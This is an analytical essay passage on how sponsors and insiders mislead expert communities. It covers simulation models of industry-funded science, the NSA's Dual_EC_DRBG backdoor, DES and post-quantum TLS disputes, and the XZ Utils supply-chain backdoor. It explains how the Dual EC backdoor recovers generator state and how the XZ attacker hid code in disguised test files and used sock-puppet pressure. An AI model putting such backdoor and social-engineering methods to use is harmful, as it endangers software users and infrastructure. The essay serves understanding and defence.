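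A sponsor's archive contains detailed records of its own payments and hopes, but little about what its rivals were funding or what the scientists would have written anyway. Someone who had started with the dairy industry's papers would have found that it funded key studies of dietary fat, and might have suspected that industry first. People also tend to exaggerate the story as they retell it. In 2018 Kearns and her colleagues said that they had never concluded that the review meaningfully shaped dietary policy. A 2026 medical review, *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk*, mentions the historians' objection but still says that the practical result was dietary guidelines based on skewed data.

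The foundation's papers contain better evidence of concealment in another project, which Kearns and Glantz described with Dorie Apollonio in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (2017). The foundation had paid for experiments on rodents, and by 1970 early results suggested that sugar raised fats in the blood with the help of gut bacteria and might be linked to bladder cancer. The foundation stopped the funding and did not publish the results. This evidence doesn't depend on guesses about the scientists' private opinions, because the foundation had specific findings that other researchers never saw. The findings were preliminary, though, and the finished study might not have confirmed them.

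## How a sponsor can mislead a field of honest researchers

The Sugar Research Foundation left its rodent experiments unpublished, and nobody can say how nutrition science would have developed if the foundation had released them. Philosophers of science have studied such questions with computer simulations, which let them run the same imaginary field many times, with and without a sponsor. The simulated researchers are honest and reason correctly from the evidence they see. A sponsor can still mislead them, or the officials who rely on them, often without any false results.

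### A field that learns from its own results

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the underlying model in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to scientists in 2007. Researchers choose between two options, which could be two drugs for the same disease. Everybody knows that option A works half the time. Option B is new, and is either slightly better than A or slightly worse. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that B is better, anywhere from 0 to 1. The simulation then repeats the same round:

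1. Researchers who think B is probably better try it on a fixed number of patients, while the others use A.
2. They all report their results to their neighbours, meaning the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. They all revise their belief in B by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. They count a neighbour's results as equal to their own.

In the simulations, B is better than A. Researchers learn nothing from trials of A, because they already know its success rate. If they all come to favour A, they stop testing B and never discover their mistake. Otherwise, the run ends with all of them almost certain that B is better.

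Even without a sponsor, some fields settle on A through bad luck. Zollman found that this happened more often when every researcher was in contact with every other than when they formed a ring and each had only two neighbours. In the fully connected field, an unlucky string of results reached everybody at once and could lead them all to give up on B. In the ring, some researchers didn't see those results and kept testing B.

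Holman and Bruner, in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (2015), added a drug company to the network of doctors. The company tests only its own drug, reports a success rate that is always a little too high, and never changes its position. The honest doctors could never settle permanently on the better drug. Once they had all abandoned the company's drug, only the company was reporting results on it, and sooner or later its figures led a doctor to try it again. More contact between doctors helped. Six doctors used the better drug 42 per cent of the time when five of them formed a ring around the sixth, and 63 per cent when they were all in contact, because fewer of them had to repeat the work of debunking the company.

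### Selective sharing

This company exaggerates, but Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, asked what a sponsor could achieve without exaggerating, using the tobacco industry as their illustration. They added policymakers to the network, who start out leaning towards A and read results but do no research. Each policymaker hears from some of the researchers. The sponsor reads every result and sends all the policymakers only the genuine ones that make B look worse than A.

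Suppose B succeeds 55 per cent of the time, the rival hypothesis is that it succeeds 45 per cent of the time, and twenty researchers each try B on ten patients. By chance alone, about 26 per cent of such studies will produce four or fewer successes, so about five of the twenty will make B look worse than A even though nobody has made an error.

Under Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds on B by 55/45, or 11/9, and each failure divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. A study with four successes and six failures multiplies the odds by (9/11)², about 0.67. A policymaker who starts at 50 per cent (odds of 1 to 1) and sees only five such studies ends up with odds of about 0.13 to 1, a belief of about 12 per cent. A policymaker with the same starting belief who sees all twenty studies, with 110 successes in 200 trials,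 ends up with odds of about 55 to 1, or about 98 per cent.

Policymakers in the simulations are better off than this, since they also hear from some researchers directly. But the average researcher in the example reports only one more success than failures, while the sponsor's five studies together contain ten more failures than successes. A policymaker who starts at 50 per cent must hear from about ten of the twenty researchers just to stay there. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a field with these numbers over many rounds. In the runs where the researchers became almost certain of B, the policymakers on average still preferred A. The effect weakened as the policymakers consulted more researchers.

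The sponsor's method works only on people who do not know about it. Suppose a policymaker knows that there were twenty studies and that the sponsor forwarded every one with four or fewer successes. If B worked only 45 per cent of the time, about ten studies should have turned out that badly. Only five did, which is evidence for B, and Bayes' rule gives a belief in B of about 98 per cent, the same as for someone who has read all twenty. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could allow for filtered evidence in a similar way, but they did not simulate it. Policymakers cannot do this when the sponsor is hidden, because they do not know that the evidence has been filtered.

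Selective sharing worked best when the difference between A and B was small, when each study was small and when policymakers consulted few researchers. A larger field often made it more effective if each policymaker still consulted the same number of people, because the sponsor had more misleading studies to choose from. Small expert communities may be easier to steer through money and personal ties, but they produce fewer misleading studies for a sponsor to share.

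A longer scientific debate gave the sponsor more time to mislead policymakers if its selection of studies outweighed what they heard from researchers, but gave them more time to move towards the truth if the honest evidence was stronger. Journalists could slow that progress without meaning to. When a simulated reporter passed on one study for each side in every round, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when they saw all the results.

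### Biased production

A sponsor can also pay for its own studies and publish only those that suit it, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. The sponsor in their model uses the same methods as everyone else and falsifies nothing. It did better with more money, and it always did best by dividing that money among the smallest studies it could run.

In the example above, a sponsor might be able to afford to test B on fifty patients. If it runs one study of all fifty, there is only about a one in five chance that B will succeed in fewer than half. If it runs fifty studies of one patient each, it can expect 22 or 23 failures, and publishing only those would lower a policymaker's confidence in B from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. This is an extreme case, because real experts would dismiss a study of one patient. But they do read studies of twenty patients, and publishing only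 the unfavourable ones would mislead them in the same way, though less strongly.

A large independent field protects against biased production because it produces more honest evidence, and the sponsor is not exploiting that evidence as it would in selective sharing. Weatherall and colleagues think selective sharing is often the better choice for the sponsor, because doing research costs money, may give an answer the sponsor does not want, and leaves a connection that critics can find.

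### Industrial selection

In the simulations of selective sharing, the researchers themselves still reach the truth. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a sponsor can mislead researchers too, and begins with a real case from cardiology.

An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, so many cardiologists expected that drugs to suppress it would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard cautiously gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, who were funded by drug companies, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding and published many papers, and the companies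 arranged for him to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. During the 1980s the quick measure became the usual one, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they killed at least tens of thousands of people.

Morganroth had used the same methods before the companies paid him, and many industry-funded researchers helped to run the trial that exposed the drugs' danger. Holman and Bruner argue that the companies did not need to corrupt anybody. The companies found researchers whose honest methods happened to favour the drugs and made those researchers more productive, which was enough because the field rewarded productivity.

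One simulation was designed to test whether a sponsor could mislead a field of twenty researchers who have no bias, even an unconscious one. In it, doing nothing succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the sponsor's drug 45 per cent. Each researcher measures success slightly differently, so the drug looks better than it is to some of them. The sponsor pays those whose methods make the drug look better by more than a set margin, which lets them run more trials. From time to time a researcher leaves, and a newcomer takes their place and copies the methods of somebody already in the field, most likely somebody who runs many trials.

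In the simulation, the more the sponsor paid, the fewer researchers chose the better option. When all the researchers measured success in the same way, the sponsor had nobody to select and so had no effect. This complicates the advice of some philosophers to use a variety of methods to protect against bias. Variety also made the simulated field less reliable even without a sponsor, so the sponsor did not cause every error.

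The simulated company knows in advance how far each researcher's methods lean, which no real company could. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, suspected that this assumption was producing the result. Their sponsor has to learn whom to fund by paying researchers and seeing what they find. They expected this to weaken the effect, but the sponsor could still prevent researchers from agreeing on the truth, and in a very varied field could lead them to the opposite conclusion. However, their model is hard on the field in another way, because only funded researchers contribute results. When the company is the sole funder, the field sees only results the company has paid for.

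The sponsor can also mislead a field by choosing which topics to fund. *Industrial Distraction* (Freeborn and O'Connor, 2025) analyses how companies fund accurate and often excellent research that misleads people about what causes a problem, as when the tobacco industry supported sound work on asbestos and lung cancer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that such research can shift blame for a product's effects from its design to its users. There is some evidence of a similar pattern in social media research, where *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that work with industry ties tends to focus on certain topics.

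### Larger studies, wider contacts and other remedies

Weatherall and colleagues recommend spending a fixed research budget on a few large studies instead of many small ones. For the field of twenty researchers, the effect of study size is as follows:

| Patients per study | Studies that mislead | Misleading studies among twenty | Belief in B of somebody who sees only those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent | About 5 | 12 per cent |
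| 100 | 13 per cent | About 3 | 3 per cent |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1 per cent | Almost always none | |

The row for 100 patients assumes three misleading studies with 47 successes each. Fewer studies mislead at this size, but those that do are stronger evidence, so someone who sees only the sponsor's selection is no safer than with smaller studies. Larger studies help because the honest results become stronger too. Two ordinary studies of 100 patients, with 55 successes each, outweigh all three misleading ones, while at ten patients per study it took ten ordinary results to cancel the sponsor's five. With 1,000 patients per study, the sponsor usually has no misleading studies to pass on.

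Researchers who cannot afford large studies can pool small ones before publishing, so that the sponsor cannot pick out results that are misleading by chance. Pooling can't include results that the sponsor has buried, which is one argument for registering trials before they begin. Neither larger studies nor pooling helps against industrial selection. If most of the field measures heartbeats instead of deaths, more data will make the estimates more precise but won't correct the error.

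Policymakers did better by consulting more researchers, whether the sponsor selected other people's results or published its own selectively. This is consistent with Zollman's finding that less contact can help a field reach the truth, because the simulated policymakers have no influence on the researchers and can consult all of them without causing them to settle on an answer too soon. Zollman's finding, which concerns contact among researchers, is also fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran his simulations over a wider range of settings. He had compared success rates of 50 and 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when B succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 per cent. With 100 researchers, the ring was right in every run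 and the fully connected field in 99 per cent of runs, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected field.

Keeping researchers apart helped only in small fields with little data and a hard question. Rosenstock and colleagues think that even there, setting minimum standards of evidence or having some researchers persist with unpromising options would be better than ignoring good data. The case for keeping researchers apart is weaker still if the network may include a biased company.

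The models of sponsors deserve some of the same suspicion. Weatherall and colleagues report that their main trends held across the settings they tried, but the sponsor had less influence when the question was easy or the studies were large. As Rosenstock and colleagues say, nobody has a good sense of which real fields match which models. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews laboratory experiments that support the general lesson that groups facing hard problems do better when their members try different things, but many of the models' other predictions about groups remain untested. Holman, Bruner, O'Connor and Weatherall wrote much of the work on sponsors in various combinations, so agreement among their papers is weaker evidence than independent confirmation.

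Researchers might also learn whom to distrust. In a version of the drug company simulation, doctors gave less weight to any source whose figures seemed implausible given their own beliefs. In one setting, doctors who had almost never prescribed the better drug prescribed it 80 per cent of the time under this rule. Gross exaggeration was easier to catch than slight exaggeration. But a doctor whom the company had already persuaded found its figures plausible and kept listening. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) found that discounting neighbours' evidence delays a field in reaching the truth, and O'Connor and Weatherall showed that some reasonable-looking rules of this kind can split a field into lasting camps. The British advisory body NICE once considered giving less weight to industry-funded trials but decided against it.

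Public funding meant to counter industrial selection can make the problem worse. When Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their model that supported the most productive researchers, it mostly rewarded people whom the sponsor had already made productive. The field did much better when the funder ignored work that industry had paid for. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that a funder often cannot tell which work that is. Routing industry money through a foundation would make this even harder.

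They simulated a funder that chose at random. Such a funder does not need to know who else is paying. When it worked alongside the company, researchers' methods had to vary more before the company could pull the field towards the wrong answer. They did not compare it with a funder that rewarded merit, and they recognise that real schemes normally check proposals for quality before drawing lots. Freeborn and O'Connor propose allocating industry's own research money by lottery, according to Northeastern University, though Freeborn does not expect any single measure to solve the problem. A company that pays for research to influence it would have little reason to join such a lottery, and a hidden sponsor could stay out of it.

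## A weakened cryptography standard: Dual_EC_DRBG

The sponsors in these simulations had to mislead a whole field, but in cryptography influencing one committee can be enough, because most software developers follow a published standard instead of choosing their own encryption methods. American standards come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit. National delegations agree on international standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

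The US National Security Agency (NSA) gives this small community expert advice, and NIST says a 2002 law directs it to consult agencies such as the NSA when it writes standards. But the NSA's main business is intercepting other people's communications, which is easier when their encryption is weak. Other committee members usually can't tell whether an NSA expert is giving honest advice or helping the agency's code-breakers.

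They had good reason to wonder in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC for short), a method of generating random numbers. The fullest account is *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015). All three are cryptographers, and Daniel Bernstein is an outspoken critic of the NSA, but much of their account rests on emails and drafts that NIST had to release under freedom of information law.

### How the back door works

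Encryption depends on secret numbers that an eavesdropper can't guess. A computer collects a little physical randomness, and a generator stretches it into as many numbers as the software needs. The generator computes each output from a secret internal value, called its state, and then updates the state. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later output.

Dual EC does this with an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Adding a point P to itself *s* times gives the point *s*P. This is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from P and *s*P to *s*. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If the state is *s*, the generator does two things:

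1. It takes the x-coordinate of *s*Q, drops the first 16 bits and outputs the remaining 30 bytes.
2. It takes the x-coordinate of *s*P as its next state.

An ordinary eavesdropper who sees the output cannot recover *s*. But there is always some number *d* for which P = *d*Q, and anyone who knows *d* can compute the generator's next state without learning *s*. They try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits to find the point *s*Q, then multiply it by *d*. This gives the next state, because *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P.

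Finding *d* from P and Q alone is as hard as breaking the curve. But whoever created Q could have multiplied P by a secret number to get Q, then worked out *d* from that number with simple arithmetic. Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* that the standard did not state where Q came from.

The attack also works in practice. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, sends some random numbers unencrypted and uses others to make secret keys. In 2014 Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others replaced P and Q in commercial software with points whose *d* they knew. On 16 processors, they could recover the generator's state in under three seconds for one product by the security company RSA, and in one to three hours for Microsoft's software.

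### How it became a standard

NIST presented Dual EC at a workshop in July 2004. NSA staff attended, but Don Johnson of the company Entrust gave the talk. He said the generator's "increased assurance" justified its extreme slowness. None of the workshop documents named a designer, and NIST later credited its standard to two of its own employees, Elaine Barker and John Kelsey. Kelsey has since confirmed that the design came from the NSA. NIST also relied on the NSA to check it. In a draft, Kelsey wrote that the mathematics was at "the limit of my competence" and asked for someone, perhaps "one of the NSA guys", to look it over.

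In October 2004 Kelsey asked Johnson where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone who had that private key could use the back door. Johnson wrote that Q could also have come from an open procedure that gave nobody the key, but that the NSA "kyboshed this idea" and did not allow him to discuss it publicly. Ten years later, Kelsey said he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

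Meanwhile, ISO had nearly finished a standard without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement, which contained Dual EC with the same P and Q. In 2005, ISO published a standard that included Dual EC.

Two employees of Certicom, an elliptic curve company, had already found the attack by January 2005 but apparently did not report it to the ANSI committee. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft did report it that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that its devices already using them needed government certification, and that others could reasonably generate their own. NIST added instructions for doing so but advised against it, and its certification rules accepted only the NSA's points.

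In the spring of 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway, and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in the Netherlands, found a different fault, a measurable bias in the output. The obvious fix was to output far fewer bits at each step, which would also have closed the back door. NIST adopted the standard that June without this change.

In March 2007, NIST revised the generator in a way that helped an attacker. In the 2006 version, software could mix fresh data into the generator's internal state at each request, which often stopped the back door from working. The revision added an extra update to the state that made the back door work again. The official reason was to protect recently generated numbers if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler change would have protected them better, but this is circumstantial evidence, since committees also make clumsy repairs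 in good faith.

### Why the warning changed so little

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Ferguson described the attack in a short talk at Crypto, the field's main annual conference. That November the security expert Bruce Schneier publicised it in an essay for *Wired*, reproduced on his blog as *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, and advised readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm.

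NIST was asking for evidence the critics could not get. They could prove that *d* existed but not that the NSA had kept a copy. Without accusing anyone, NIST could instead have asked the NSA to show how it had made Q, or generated a new Q itself by an open procedure and recommended that one.

Dual EC was thousands of times slower than its rivals, and by the end of 2007 public cryptographers considered it dead. But NIST's public list of certified products showed it in dozens of commercial software libraries. RSA had made it the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their products, so developers who kept the default settings used Dual EC without choosing it. The warning had reached people who would never have used the algorithm, but not those already using it.

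On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The agency had privately called its effort to push the standard on the international group "a challenge in finesse". NIST then advised against using Dual EC and removed it from its recommendations in April 2014.

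In December 2013, Menn (2013) reported in the Reuters article *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA, and that the deal made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. According to IBTimes UK's *Edward Snowden NSA Scandal*, Reuters had two sources familiar with the contract, and the sum was more than a third of what the division selling BSAFE had earned in the previous year.

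RSA categorically denied having made a secret contract to build in a "known flawed" generator. The wording of this denial would still be true if the company had taken the money without knowing of the flaw. However, as Princeton's CITP blog notes, RSA kept shipping Dual EC as the default until NIST acted in September 2013, six years after the public warning. At least nine speakers withdrew from the company's 2014 conference. ASIS's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014) reports that the executive chairman, Arthur Coviello, argued there that press coverage had left out details that exonerated RSA.

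Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, gave a more innocent explanation in May 2014. He said the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and had told the committee that "nobody else is gonna use it, because it looks ugly". This explains why the NSA wanted its own points certified, but not why it stopped Johnson from discussing a safer Q, or why it would pay a company to make the generator the default if it expected nobody else to use it. George also said that nobody had managed to generate their own points and carry out the attack in real life, but Bernstein and his co-authors had done so in a paper posted the month before.

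The NSA hid its authorship from the public and its reasons from NIST. Nobody outside the agency has seen *d*, and there is no public record of what, if anything, the agency read with it. But the NSA's intent is unusually well documented, and the effect on the experts' work is visible in the text of the standards.

### The earlier suspicion about DES

Cryptographers had suspected the NSA of sabotaging a standard once before. In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed with secret advice from the NSA. Outsiders objected that IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the cipher's substitution tables, which scramble the data, and that the key was only 56 bits long. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography, warned that an agency with enough money could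 build a machine to try every key.

The tables turned out to be good. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers by comparing how they encrypt related messages, and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, revealed that the team had known of the attack since 1974 and had built the tables to withstand it. They had kept quiet because publishing their reasons would have revealed the technique. Accounts differ on how much credit the NSA deserves. According to the agency's internal history, it helped strengthen the tables.

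The critics were right that the DES key was too short. According to the same history, the NSA had wanted a key of only 48 bits and compromised on 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

The agency had therefore probably strengthened the DES tables, whose design it kept secret, and weakened the key, whose length was public. Anyone could estimate the cost of trying every key, but outsiders took more than a decade to learn that the tables were sound. That the tables proved sound was weak evidence that the agency's next secret choice would be. The weaknesses also differed, since a short key helps every attacker with enough computers, while the flaw in Dual EC mainly helps whoever holds *d*.

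### New rules and old competitions

After the Snowden reports, NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to bring in outside experts to review how it wrote cryptographic standards. The experts identified "shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" that had let Dual EC into the standards despite known concerns. In July 2014, the committee reported that NIST must be able to judge the NSA's advice independently and reject it where necessary. Kelsey's notes show why NIST needed that independence. NIST finished its new rules in March 2016, after two rounds of public comment, but it still had to consult the NSA, as Congress required.

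A more technical protection is to use constants whose origin anyone can check. The designer might derive Q from the digits of pi by a published recipe, which leaves little room to choose a point with a known *d*. This is much better than an unexplained constant, but a dishonest designer can still choose the recipe. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, show that the difficulty of sabotaging a curve depends on what the public will accept as proof of its origin. Suppose one curve in a thousand had a weakness known only to the designer. Ten innocent-looking decisions with two options each, such as pi or *e*, would give 1,024 possible curves. The chance that at least one was weak would be about 64 per cent, and the designer could then publish the recipe that produced it.

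Open competitions give an insider less control. NIST had already run one to choose the successor to DES. In 1997 it invited designs from anywhere in the world, accepted fifteen, and let the competitors attack one another's work in public before choosing a Belgian entry in 2000. NIST therefore knew how to protect a standard, but it did not hold a competition for Dual EC a few years later.

International delegates also became less willing to trust the NSA. In 2013 the agency published two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, under its own name, and the United States proposed them to ISO. Delegates from several allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, resisted. Some cited Dual EC and complained that the NSA had not fully explained its design choices. The NSA dropped the weaker versions, but in 2018 the delegates rejected the rest too. Nobody had found a back door in either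 cipher, and ISO accepted both in a separate standard for radio-frequency tags. The delegates may have turned down two sound, efficient designs, but they had no quick way to check whether the ciphers were sound.

### The dispute over post-quantum standards

A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA encryption and elliptic curves. To prepare for this, NIST held another international competition, and in August 2024 it published the winning method for agreeing on secret keys as a standard called ML-KEM. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that maintains TLS, has since argued about whether to document a version of TLS that uses ML-KEM alone. The alternative is a hybrid that combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, so an attacker has to break both.

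In April 2025 the TLS working group asked its members whether to adopt the ML-KEM-only draft. Of the 30 people who answered, 23 were in favour, 6 were against and 1 was ambivalent. Bernstein, who opposed adoption, appealed repeatedly. That October the IESG (2025), the IETF's steering group, declined to reopen his complaints about procedure but asked the area director, Paul Wouters, to check whether the group had reached a consensus.

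Wouters concluded that it had, and summarized both sides' arguments for the IETF (2025). Supporters said that governments and companies that follow NIST's standards needed the option, and that using one method was simpler than combining two. Opponents answered that a failsafe is better than none and adds almost no overhead. They also feared that outsiders would take a published document as approval of the option, although the draft would mark it as not recommended. Wouters rejected the comparison with an algorithm dictated by one state, because cryptographers from many countries had publicly tested ML-KEM's predecessor for years.

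An open competition makes a planted flaw like the one in Dual EC much less likely, but it cannot rule out an undiscovered mathematical weakness, which the hybrid protects against. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, notes that none of the objectors says ML-KEM is broken today. They worry that spies are already recording encrypted traffic and could read whatever was sent under ML-KEM alone if a break is found later.

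Bernstein also objects to the NSA's influence. His April 2026 complaint to a higher IETF board, *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (Bernstein, 2026), devotes two sections to the agency. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a post campaigning against the draft, Andrew Lee (2026) complained that an NSA employee who had never appeared on the mailing list before had voted for the draft from his work address. Unlike the NSA's part in Dual EC, this participation was open, so anyone counting votes could allow for it. The agency's reasons are harder to check. It may simply want a reference for government systems that must use ML-KEM alone, as its supporters suppose.

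The two camps also do not divide neatly. Salz (2026), who had voted against adopting the draft, called Lee's list of arguments a biased subset and said that moderators had restricted Bernstein's posts because he refused to follow the list's rules. Dukhovni (2026), a supporter, replied that the draft only specifies how to use ML-KEM alone for people who choose to.

The working group's first final review of the draft, in late 2025, ended without consensus. Lee says the second went 22 to 21 against publication. After a third, the chairs declared rough consensus on 19 July 2026 and put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, they declined to give further details. Ivezic thinks the decision was defensible but faults the chairs for publishing a fraction nobody can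 reproduce. The hybrid, Kwiatkowski and Stebila (2026), became an IETF standards-track document in August. The ML-KEM-only text, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), was still a draft in September. Its security section cites the 2014 study of attacks on Dual EC.

The NSA's double role came into question again on 2 December 2026, when it and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The offices did not say which cryptography was affected. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security specialist Soghoian (2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, suspects an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. If he is right, the hybrid's second layer is weaker than its defenders assumed, though keeping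 it would still do little harm. Soghoian calls the NSA the most useful public source of technical information on the discoveries, even though many cryptographers regard it as a malicious actor. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, a question only people with access to classified information could answer.

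## A false identity in a volunteer software project: XZ Utils

The NSA could influence Dual EC because it already advised the people who wrote the standard, but a stranger has to earn that kind of position first. Between 2021 and 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan earned one in XZ Utils, a free file-compression program, and used that position to plant a back door that let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's servers.

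Other programmers relied on XZ's developers much as officials rely on experts, and accepted their work without checking it. But the developers did not advise governments, so they were not an epistemic community in Haas's sense.

### One volunteer and a great many users

Lasse Collin, who lives in Finland, designed the XZ file format with some help between 2005 and 2008. XZ files are about 30 per cent smaller than those compressed with the older gzip format, and programmers widely adopted XZ for distributing Linux, the free operating system that runs on many of the internet's servers. Organisations such as Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora assemble Linux distributions from thousands of software packages. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils.

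One especially dangerous example of these connections involved OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use XZ on its own, but several distributions had modified it to signal the rest of the system when it had started, and this small addition also happened to load XZ. Whoever controlled XZ could therefore interfere with logins.

About half a dozen people had worked on the project in its early days. By 2021 Collin was looking after it alone, without pay.

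### A helpful stranger and some impatient users

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which reconstructs the affair from public messages and code records, traces Tan's involvement to October 2021, when Tan sent a small, harmless contribution to the project's mailing list. Tan then sent more, which still look sound, and Collin began adding them to XZ in early 2022.

That April, someone called Jigar Kumar complained on the mailing list that one of Tan's contributions was still waiting. Collin had already accepted four of Tan's other contributions. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and said Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role in future.

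The emails then became harsher. Kumar wrote in June that "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer", meaning someone who could approve changes and publish new versions. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, but "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. The next day Kumar publicly asked Tan why Tan couldn't approve the change himself. A week later Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

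Kumar and Ens made the demands, so Tan could keep contributing useful work. The two were probably sock puppets, though nobody has proved it. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* (2024) found that where such users had Proton Mail accounts, the encryption keys dated from the day of their first message or a few days earlier. Users can replace their keys, so the accounts may have been older. But the users had no other presence online under those names, and their only recorded interest was in getting XZ to move faster. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Intercept that this fitted the pattern of sock puppet networks but could also be coincidence.

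It is also unclear how much the pressure influenced Collin. In May, before the worst of the emails, he had already mentioned a bigger role for Tan, whose work he valued for good reason. The two also corresponded privately, so the public messages show only part of how he came to trust Tan. Collin was exhausted, and the complaints may only have hastened a decision he was already close to making.

*Closing the Chain* (2025) sorted the attack into 35 techniques and had to add a new category for these emails, because security checklists don't normally cover emotional pressure on a volunteer.

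### From contributor to maintainer

By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and bug reports went to both men. In March 2023 Tan first released a new version, and redirected warnings from Google's free automated testing service to Tan's own address. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) lists other steps, including reviewing other people's code, moving the project to a different hosting site and gradually taking over its contact with users. It concludes that such behaviour is hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic, honest contributor's.

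In February 2024, more than two years after first contributing to the project, Tan released the version with the back door. Tan had hidden the malicious code in files disguised as test data. A script included in the packaged release, but not in the public source code, added the malicious code to XZ when a distribution built its own copy.

Tan then had to get the distributions to adopt the release. Tan wrote to a developer at the software company Red Hat, asking to include it in Fedora. An account under the name Hans Jansen, which had contributed to XZ the previous summer and seemed to have no other online presence, asked Debian to take the latest version, and several other unknown accounts supported the request.

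### How Andres Freund found it

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, had no connection with XZ. He was measuring a tiny difference in speed on an otherwise idle computer when he saw OpenSSH occasionally using the processor heavily. He looked into it, and his tool could not name the code that was running. Freund gave this account in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), where he corrected the popular story that he had first noticed a login taking half a second too long. Mastronardi's *Half a Second* (2026) is one work that tells the popular story. Freund noticed the delay later, and it helped him because the back door switched itself off under examination and he could tell from the timing whether it was active. His public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*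 (2024), gave login times of about 0.3 seconds without the back door and 0.8 seconds with it.

Freund had missed the backdoor once before, in late February, when an automated test of PostgreSQL failed because of the new version of XZ. He looked for the cause, ran out of time and silenced the warning, hoping the next version would fix the problem. He doubts he would have found the backdoor in March if he had not remembered the earlier failure.

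Red Hat's distributions also showed errors in early March. Tan published a decoy fix, then quietly altered the back door so that the errors stopped. Automated checks had produced real clues, but the people who received them either lacked the time to follow them up or accepted a trusted maintainer's explanation. Debian adopted the compromised version, moved it a stage closer to general release, and then adopted its replacement.

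Freund could investigate further because any outsider could take XZ apart and rebuild it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's administrator said the discovery was possible only because the project was open. But openness was not enough. Anyone could have inspected the releases for nearly five weeks, and as far as is known nobody else found the back door. Even Freund first blamed Debian, because he could not reproduce the fault from the public source code.

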